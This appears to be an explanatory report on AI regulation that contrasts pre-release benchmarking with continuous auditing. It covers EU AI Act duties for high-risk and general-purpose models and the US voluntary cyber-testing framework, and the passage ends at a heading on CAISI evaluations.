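# Continuous auditing and pre-release benchmarking in AI regulation

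## What separates a benchmark test before release from an audit of a system in use?

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence to screen job applicants, decide on loans and answer customers' questions, and regulators want evidence that these systems work without causing unacceptable harm. Before release, that evidence usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to measure and compare AI models. Once a system is in use, the evidence usually comes from an audit, in which someone judges, based on evidence, whether a system or an organisation meets stated requirements. In continuous auditing, software repeats the audit while the system runs, on a schedule or when something changes.

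People in the field use these words loosely. Developers mostly use "evals" to mean benchmarks, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), although evaluation properly covers any systematic assessment of an AI system. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on AI policy, Bogen regretted that "audit" does not reliably mean independent verification of a specific fact. NIST, the US standards institute, was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation when it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

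### Where the terms come from

The word "benchmark" comes from surveying, where it meant a groove cut into a surface to support a levelling rod, so that everyone measured heights from the same point. Computer engineers borrowed the word for tests that compare machines or programs against a reference, and machine-learning researchers took it from them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a benchmark as a test dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as its shared way of comparing models. The dataset pairs each input with the desired output, and the metric turns the model's answers into a measure of success, usually a single number. Government measurement of this kind is older than the current AI industry; NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification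 in the late 1960s.

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model or system before it goes into use. Benchmarking is one kind, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, is another. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, leaves red-teaming out of its guidance on automated evaluations. Benchmarks are popular partly because they are cheap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

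Auditing developed in accounting, where an auditor compares a company's books with the rules for financial reporting. Product safety supplied much of the remaining vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, developed from a short list its drafters compiled for certifying manufactured goods. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, service, organisation or other object meets the requirements set for it. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* applies the idea to high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes that the Act lists as needing strict requirements, such as hiring or credit.

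An audit can be part of a conformity assessment. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The criteria must therefore exist before the audit starts. The auditor doesn't have to come from outside the organisation, since ISO also counts internal audits, which an organisation conducts on itself.

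Monitoring began in software operations. By 2008 many software teams had adopted DevOps, which joins development to daily operation and automates the testing in between, and MLOps later extended this practice to machine learning. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace this history for NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, and use "monitoring" for any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation. Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act is a narrower, legal requirement. The provider, the party that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must collect and review experience from the system's use so that it notices when something needs correcting.

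One reason to keep measuring a system in use is drift, a change over time in the data it receives or in its behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. Measurement alone, such as charting error rates, is monitoring. The results become audit evidence when someone compares them with a requirement and records whether the system met it.

### The support-ticket assistant

An example helps to distinguish the two practices. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), published by the European standards body ETSI, illustrates a method for continuous auditing with an imaginary company, ACME Support Solutions. ACME develops an assistant for its customer support teams. It reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for a human agent to use. The main danger is that a summary or log file repeats a customer's name, email address or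 phone number, which might then be stored insecurely or sent out in a reply. Summarising tickets would not ordinarily be a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so ACME's firmer duties come from data-protection law, but the same steps would also work for a hiring tool.

Suppose ACME is choosing a model for the assistant. Its developers could build a benchmark by pairing a thousand old tickets with good summaries written by people, then scoring each candidate model on how closely its summaries match. Model A might score 87 and model B 82, which would help ACME choose between them.

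An auditor of the finished product would start from the requirement that no customer's personal data appear in clear text in the assistant's answers or logs. In ETSI's version, software scans the production logs and a sample of outputs, calculates the proportion of entries in which it detects personal data, and compares that with a limit of 0.5%. The example report for July 2025 gives a rate of 0.3%, so the assistant passes.

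The two checks differ first in when they happen. ACME's benchmark score describes the model on the day of the test, and Eriksson and colleagues criticise this "one-time testing logic" in AI evaluation. The scan for personal data runs every week and whenever ACME deploys a new version. If customers start pasting whole email threads into their tickets, names and addresses will appear far more often than they did in the old tickets. The benchmark score will still be 87, but the leak rate may well rise, and the next scan would pick up the leaks that it can recognise.

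Benchmarks and audits also differ in what they examine. A benchmark usually tests the model alone, but the assistant consists of a model, its instructions, the ticket database, the log files and an agent who may or may not read the draft carefully. Rao and colleagues point out that models often sit inside larger systems and workflows that benchmarks do not currently measure. A leak could arise there even if the model were faultless, for instance if other software copied the raw ticket into a log. ACME's audit might find such a leak because it covers logs as well as answers. This difference does not always hold, because *Audit Cards* (2025) also recognises "model audits", which exclude the application and the company's governance.

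A benchmark score shows how a model compares with other models, and researchers call the model with the best score the state of the art. From scores of 87 and 82, ACME can tell which of two models summarises better, but not whether either is good enough for customers to use. An audit needs a limit that separates a pass from a fail, and someone has to choose it. ACME's engineers would have preferred a limit of zero but settled on 0.5% because scanning tools raise false alarms. In a batch of 10,000 answers and log entries, 50 could contain detected personal data and the assistant would still pass. How much a pass should reassure a regulator depends on whether that limit is sensible.

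The results also lead to different actions. After a benchmark, ACME can still release the assistant, hold it back or switch models. During an audit in use, the assistant is already handling real tickets, and a bad finding leads to repairs. In ETSI's other worked example, a model forecasts demand for an online shop. Its drift index is 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the report lists the system as temporarily non-conformant and gives the provider eight days to retrain it on recent data.

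If repair is not enough, the EU AI Act also provides for withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers, the parties using them in their own work, already have, and means returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, however, "withdrawal" means cancelling a statement of conformity, and the product itself may stay in place.

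### Where the two overlap

Benchmarks can be used after release, and audits can take place before it. ISO accepts test results as objective evidence, and *Audit Cards* treats the evaluation as the assessment that auditors run on a model during an audit, before or after deployment. That evaluation can be a benchmark. For example, ACME could write 1,000 artificial tickets, each containing a phone number, and count the summaries that repeat one. If ACME uses this test to compare models before release, it is an ordinary benchmark. ACME could also rerun the same test after every update and use the result as audit evidence, with the 0.5% limit allowing at most five summaries to repeat a phone number.

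Audits can also take place before release. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes the EU AI Act as combining conformity assessment before high-risk systems reach the market with continuous monitoring and market surveillance afterwards. Tests before release can also produce verdicts as well as scores. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems before marketing them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which a system either passes or fails. The Act also uses comparisons between models. It defines the "high-impact capabilities" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

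Some audits are as narrow as any benchmark. Bogen gives the example of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, under which an independent auditor measures one specific kind of bias. Such an audit makes companies easy to compare but is poorly suited to discovering forms of discrimination that nobody had thought to measure. Bogen also writes that an audit before release can still change the design but may miss harms that appear only in the real world, while an outside audit after release comes too late to shape the original product.

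Writers disagree on whether an audit is necessarily retrospective. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" for ongoing work aimed at improvement, because it takes "audit" to suggest something retrospective and punitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) keeps "audit" and does not specify in its definition when one takes place. Under that definition, an outside party with deep access to non-public information rigorously evaluates a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verifies the developer's safety and security claims. The second usage seems more practical for regulation, since the Act's conformity assessment would otherwise be hard to classify.

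The term "continuous" also needs care. ETSI defines continuous auditing as an ongoing process, typically in real time or close to it, but the ticket assistant is scanned only once a week and at each deployment. A leak that begins the day after a scan could go unmeasured for six days if no deployment triggers another scan. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" requiring regular systematic review and updating, but doesn't specify an interval. Rao and colleagues call monitoring only "potentially" continuous. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has a plainer term, surveillance, for the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep a statement of conformity valid. Periodic checks may be adequate for a ticket assistant, but a regulator who wants more frequent ones has to specify the interval.

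People also confuse when a rule applies with when it is enforced. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes "rule timing", the stage of a system's life that a rule governs, from "scrutiny timing", the stage at which someone checks compliance. If a rule required ACME to test its assistant for leaks before release, a regulator could demand the results in advance and refuse permission if they were poor. It could also allow the release and examine the test records a year later, when a customer complains. ACME must test before release in both cases, but the regulator has a chance to prevent the leak only in the first. The regulator has no such choice with a rule about results in actual use, because ACME's real leak rate does not exist until the assistant has handled real tickets.

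## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems before and after they reach the market?

The EU AI Act gives the companies behind a high-risk system duties both before and after release. Suppose a software company develops a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a supermarket chain buys it to hire staff for its shops. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Most of their duties will start on 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act with the changes marked.

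The provider may first try to show that its tool is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in listed areas such as hiring if they pose no significant risk of harm. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that a provider relying on this exemption must still document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see it. A tool that helps decide who gets an interview would probably not be exempt.

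### Before the tool goes on sale

Work on the hiring tool begins with risk management under Article 9. The provider identifies the risks the tool could pose to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. One obvious risk is that the tool ranks women lower for reasons unrelated to the job. In Osborne Clarke's text, the provider must reduce such a risk through design as far as technically feasible, control what it cannot remove, and give the deployer the information it needs. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or what counts as acceptable, so for a hiring tool the provider decides.

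Testing must show that the tool performs consistently for its purpose and meets the Act's requirements. The provider can test at any point in development, including under real-world conditions, but must test before release. Under Article 10, the test data should be sufficiently representative of the people the tool will assess and should reflect the place and setting of its use. A test on applications for office jobs in Paris would be poor evidence of how well a tool ranks shop staff in Warsaw.

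Article 15 requires the tool to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", withstand errors and faults, be protected against attacks, and perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. The article gives no number. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), a proposed framework for verifying compliance with the Act, notes that appropriate accuracy depends on the use and its risks. The provider therefore picks a metric, such as how often the tool's ten highest-ranked candidates include the person recruiters eventually hire, and declares the expected level in the instructions for use. The supermarket can later compare the tool's performance with that figure.

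Article 15(2) of the Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, "as appropriate", in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. This duty is weak because it doesn't oblige the Commission to produce a benchmark for hiring tools, or a provider to run one that already exists. A provider can meet its own testing duty with data and metrics of its choice, so a regulator might be unable to tell which of two hiring tools is better when both have a declared accuracy of 90%.

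The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing and maintaining the tool. Under Article 17, these must cover how to handle modifications, how to report serious incidents, and what management and staff are responsible for. They must also describe the tests to run before, during and after development, and how often to run them, so the Act requires a testing schedule but lets the provider write it. The provider puts evidence of compliance in the technical documentation, which it must complete before release, keep up to date and keep available to the authorities for ten years.

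### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a hiring tool, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the provider carries out this assessment itself, through a procedure called internal control. Nobody outside the company has to examine the test results before the tool is used. The provider then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking the tool needs for the EU market, and registers the tool.

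Internal control applies to almost every use in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas, except biometrics. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. The provider has this choice only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards (European technical standards that support the Act) or common specifications that serve the same purpose. If it has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body.

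Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, found the first draft of the Act unclear on this point. They read it as allowing internal control only for systems that already complied, and asked how a provider could know that before assessing its system. Under Article 43 as adopted, the choice of procedure for biometric systems depends on the standards the provider has applied, which it knows before the assessment. Providers of hiring tools have no choice of procedure.

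Mökander and colleagues compared conformity assessment by the provider with internal auditing. An internal auditor can see how a company develops its product and can influence the design while it is still easy to change, but may collude with the people being audited. An outside auditor has less reason to flatter the company, but often lacks access to its internal processes. The Commission defended internal control in 2021 partly because expertise in AI auditing was only beginning to develop. Mökander and colleagues accepted that this was a problem but wanted stronger safeguards around internal checks.

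Article 43(6) of the final Act lets the Commission require notified bodies to assess hiring tools and the other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until it does, the main outside check on a hiring tool comes after release.

### Which changes force a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers the tool as the provider designed and planned it at the time. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the provider doesn't intend to sell the changed version and the supermarket just keeps using it. In Osborne Clarke's text of the definitions, a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the tool's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider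 assessed the tool.

Suppose the provider replaces the language model inside the hiring tool, and the new model is less accurate for applicants writing in a second language. The provider needs a new assessment if the first one did not plan for the replacement and the loss of accuracy affects compliance. It also needs one if it makes an unplanned change that extends the tool's purpose from recruitment to choosing staff for promotion. A new colour scheme on the recruiters' screen would not normally require one, because it affects neither compliance nor the tool's purpose.

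Systems that continue to learn after release would be difficult to regulate if every adjustment required a new assessment. Article 43 therefore exempts changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. If the provider states there that the hiring tool will retrain every month on the supermarket's recent hiring decisions, the retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification. Article 13 also requires the provider to describe the planned changes in the deployer's instructions. Retraining could carry past preferences for certain applicants into future rankings, and Article 15 requires the provider to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

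For a biometric system under outside assessment, a notified body examines the documentation containing the provider's plan for future changes. For a hiring tool, the provider assesses its own plan, and no one else has to agree to it. The Act doesn't say how much change a plan may cover. A provider might write only that it will update the model to improve results, which could cover almost anything. A better plan would name the new data, the metrics and the lowest acceptable score. The wording of Article 43 favours the more specific plan, since it refers to pre-determined changes to the system "and its performance", and it is hard to see how a provider could fix performance in advance without a figure.

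The definition seems to leave out drift, because it covers only changes to the AI system itself. If the supermarket opens shops in another region and different people start to apply, the tool may become less accurate. On a plain reading, the provider would not need a new conformity assessment, however large the drop in accuracy, but it would have to detect and correct the problem under the Act's rules for systems in use.

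### Once the supermarket uses the tool

Detecting such a problem depends on records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically over their lifetime, so that the companies can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system's operation. It lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a hiring tool has more freedom over what to log, but if the tool doesn't log its rankings, nobody may be able to calculate later whether men ranked higher than equally qualified women. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if an applicant complains after eight. They must keep them longer if the tool's purpose calls for it, and data-protection law or other rules can set a different period.

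*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, lists the supermarket's own duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff with the authority to intervene, and make sure any input data under its control is relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. The supermarket monitors the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions are likely to lead to weak monitoring. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use of the tool.

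The provider's main duty after release is post-market monitoring. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the tool still complies with the Act. The provider bases this work on a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before release. For the hiring tool, the plan might require quarterly figures on how many men and women applied and how many of each reached an interview.

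The provider could have difficulty obtaining those figures. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". Neither article gives the provider an express right to particular figures from the supermarket. Mökander and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty in the draft, since a provider often does not operate the system it must monitor, and contracts can give someone else control of the logs. A sensible provider would secure access to the data in its sales contract.

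As part of risk management, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that the monitoring data reveals. If the provider has reason to believe that the tool no longer conforms to the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate, and to inform its deployers. These duties would apply to drift even though drift does not trigger a new conformity assessment.

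Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for hiring tools, because discriminatory rankings could breach equality law. *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The 2021 draft set a single outer limit of 15 days, according to Mökander and colleagues.

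These deadlines suit sudden failures better than gradual discrimination. A pattern of bias may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of applications, and a company that never makes the comparison may never become aware of it. The outer limit runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Authorities therefore have reason to examine monitoring plans closely and not to treat an absence of incident reports as evidence that a tool is fair.

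After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act's product rules, have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. Even without an incident, they can make a reasoned request for documents showing that the system meets the Act's requirements and for access to any logs under the provider's control, and the provider must comply.

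The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will normally supervise the provider of a hiring tool if the same company, or two companies in the same group, developed both the tool and the general-purpose model underneath it. The Office has powers to request information, inspect premises and impose fines. The supermarket would remain under its national authority. The general-purpose model itself has separate rules.

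### Continuous auditing or only monitoring?

Mökander and colleagues saw the draft Act as a proposal for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, although it used other terms for it. They defined auditing broadly, as a structured process for assessing whether past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant standards or norms. By that definition, both conformity assessment before release and post-market monitoring are forms of auditing. The two are linked because the monitoring plan is part of the documentation that supports the declaration of conformity.

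They also thought that the two mechanisms examine different things. Conformity assessment includes elements of a functionality audit, which examines the reasons for using a system, and a code audit, which examines its source code. Monitoring adds an impact audit, which examines the effects of the system's outputs. An assessor could study the reasons for using the hiring tool to rank applicants, and how its software works, before its release, but evidence of who gets interviews at the supermarket comes only after the tool is in use.

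The final Act keeps both mechanisms, but it does not require continuous auditing in the stricter, automated sense. Article 72 comes close because it requires evidence and names the requirements against which the provider should be able to evaluate "continuous compliance". But it doesn't require automation, a fixed interval or a formal finding after each check. The provider makes those choices, including the testing frequency that Article 17 requires it to set. A weekly automated audit of the kind that ETSI describes could meet these duties, but a slower manual review might also be enough for a small provider with a stable tool.

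Buscemi and colleagues similarly write that the law requires "continuous monitoring, not merely point-in-time certification". They list insufficient attention to the period after release among the persistent problems in putting the Act into practice. Their framework matches the Act's requirements with practical checks, including drift detection as a test of robustness. For this test they cite a manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, rather than an article of the Act. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test, though a provider could reasonably decide that it needs drift detection to keep its tool accurate.

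The Act provides for recurring audits where a notified body supervises the provider's quality management system. Mökander and colleagues quote this rule from Annex VII of the draft, which requires the notified body to carry out "periodic audits" to check that the provider maintains and applies the quality management system, and to give the provider a report. The 2026 amendments extended this part of the annex to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the marked changes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* show. These audits take place at intervals rather than continuously, and they concern the provider's procedures more than the AI system's daily output. A hiring tool under internal control doesn't receive them.

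### The delay, the standards and the missing guidance

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The main reasons they gave were that standards and other guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Without the delay, providers would have had to comply before knowing in detail what compliance required.

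The first of the missing standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, now exists. The European standards bodies circulated a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), for comment in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, they adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the EU's Official Journal.

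That step has legal value for providers because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as applicable in any sector and part of a broader suite. The standard should help the hiring company organise its tests and records under Article 17, but as a management standard it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be under Article 15.

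The original Act required the Commission to adopt a mandatory template for monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. Authorities may find it harder to compare plans that follow different formats. If the Commission meets the deadline, the hiring company will have three months to use the guidance before its main duties begin.

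The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on serious incidents, but released only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act* notice, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the reports relate to duties under other EU laws (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). Companies could comment until 7 November 2025.

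The delay does not cover Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that legislators postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that monitoring and incident reporting already apply to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. By the same reasoning, they would apply to hiring tools. Yet the postponed sections contain both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* places the high-risk rules in 2027 and 2028, so providers with a monitoring duty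 before then would have little to measure compliance against.

Older systems have a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells even one copy of its hiring tool before the new rules apply, the European Parliament and Council allow it to keep selling that model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider a reason to put off improvements. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 will need an assessment first.

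## How are general-purpose and frontier models checked before and after release?

A general-purpose model may be used in thousands of products, including some its provider did not anticipate, so checking one hiring tool reveals little about the model's other uses. Lawmakers therefore regulate the models separately from the products and concentrate on the most capable models, often called frontier models. The EU, California and New York impose duties on the companies that develop them, while the US federal government and the UK mostly ask developers to volunteer their models for testing.

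### Which models carry "systemic risk"

The EU reserves its strictest model rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter 5*, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class, with or without an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts.

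In practice, the amount of computation used in training will often determine how a model is classified before anyone runs a benchmark. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (the values it learns) by the tokens in its training data (roughly, pieces of words), and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations and so exceeds the limit. Its developer can calculate this before there is a finished model to test.

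Computing power is a crude measure, because one company may get a much better model than another from the same amount. Benchmarks can help correct for this. A provider whose model is above the limit may argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and weak benchmark results would support that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. These include benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and access to tools, and the number of its users.

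Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds and benchmarks should both be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing or failing score, so if the Commission designated a model as posing systemic risk because it solved 80% of a set of programming tasks, it would have to explain why that score indicates a risk of large-scale harm.

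### What the provider must do in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

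The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. A provider that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55, but has to show its compliance another way.

Suppose a provider that follows the Code is worried that its new model could carry out cyberattacks. The provider first writes a framework that defines levels of risk by what the model can do and states which levels it will not accept. For example, it might not accept a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. During training, the provider runs lighter, automated tests at points it chose in advance.

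The provider then does a full assessment before release, which may use sets of questions, benchmarks, red-teaming or studies of how much the model helps a beginner. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators should also test the model, unless the provider can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The provider then compares the results with the limits in its framework, leaving a margin for error, and decides whether to release the model.

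The provider must send a report on this work to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, by the time of release. The Code allows a short delay if the provider sends an interim version. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. As with the hiring tool, the company that built the product judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but here an authority receives the reasoning without having to ask for it.

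After release, the provider must look for signs that its assessment was wrong. Under the Code, it can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, and follow reports of incidents elsewhere. It should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model. The provider must update its report when new facts undermine the original reasoning, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The Code is stricter here than Article 72, which sets no interval for monitoring the hiring tool.

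The Code also sets deadlines for a provider's first report on a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Providers need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What the Commission can do itself

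For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Its AI Office received information and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff discuss with a provider how it assesses and reduces risk. These dialogues remain the Commission's preferred first step. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

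The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, its weights (learned parameters), and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model, and can have at least as much access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, where this protects the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This helps prevent the provider from seeing the test questions and preparing a model for them.

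The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it checks their independence, it considers any contract they have had with the provider, or with another provider, over at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object to an expert, but must give reasons.

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If a model seems dangerous and the case is urgent, the Commission can order temporary measures without waiting for that process, such as keeping the model off the market, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the rules.

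The Act allows the Commission to test models but doesn't oblige it to test every one, and staffing may limit how often it does. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

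The AI Office also has other sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool for whistleblowers who work with providers and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts also support the AI Office's work. These channels could matter more than routine testing, since an employee may know about a problem that no benchmark covers.

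### The American framework that nobody can read

The US government has no comparable power to demand a model. President Trump set out its current approach on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

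The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A developer that offered only three days of access would still meet the wording. The order also bars reading this section as authorising a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

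The order does not provide for repeated checks once a model is in public use. It also concentrates on cyberattacks, so a model that gives dangerous advice about chemistry or deceives its users could pass without being tested for either problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

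The White House announced in August that the framework was finished. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps. But they would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September.

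The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A coalition from the left and right also wants the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours large companies because they have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

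The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them and a list of difficult hacking tasks might help attackers. This doesn't explain why it also withholds the procedure. It could publish how long reviews last, which kinds of capability it tests and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions.

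The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, while nobody outside is responsible for catching mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would add time and cost, but would allow an independent check without making the benchmark public.

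The order doesn't compel developers to cooperate, but they may have reason to because the US government doesn't rely only on voluntary measures. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### Evaluations by CAISI

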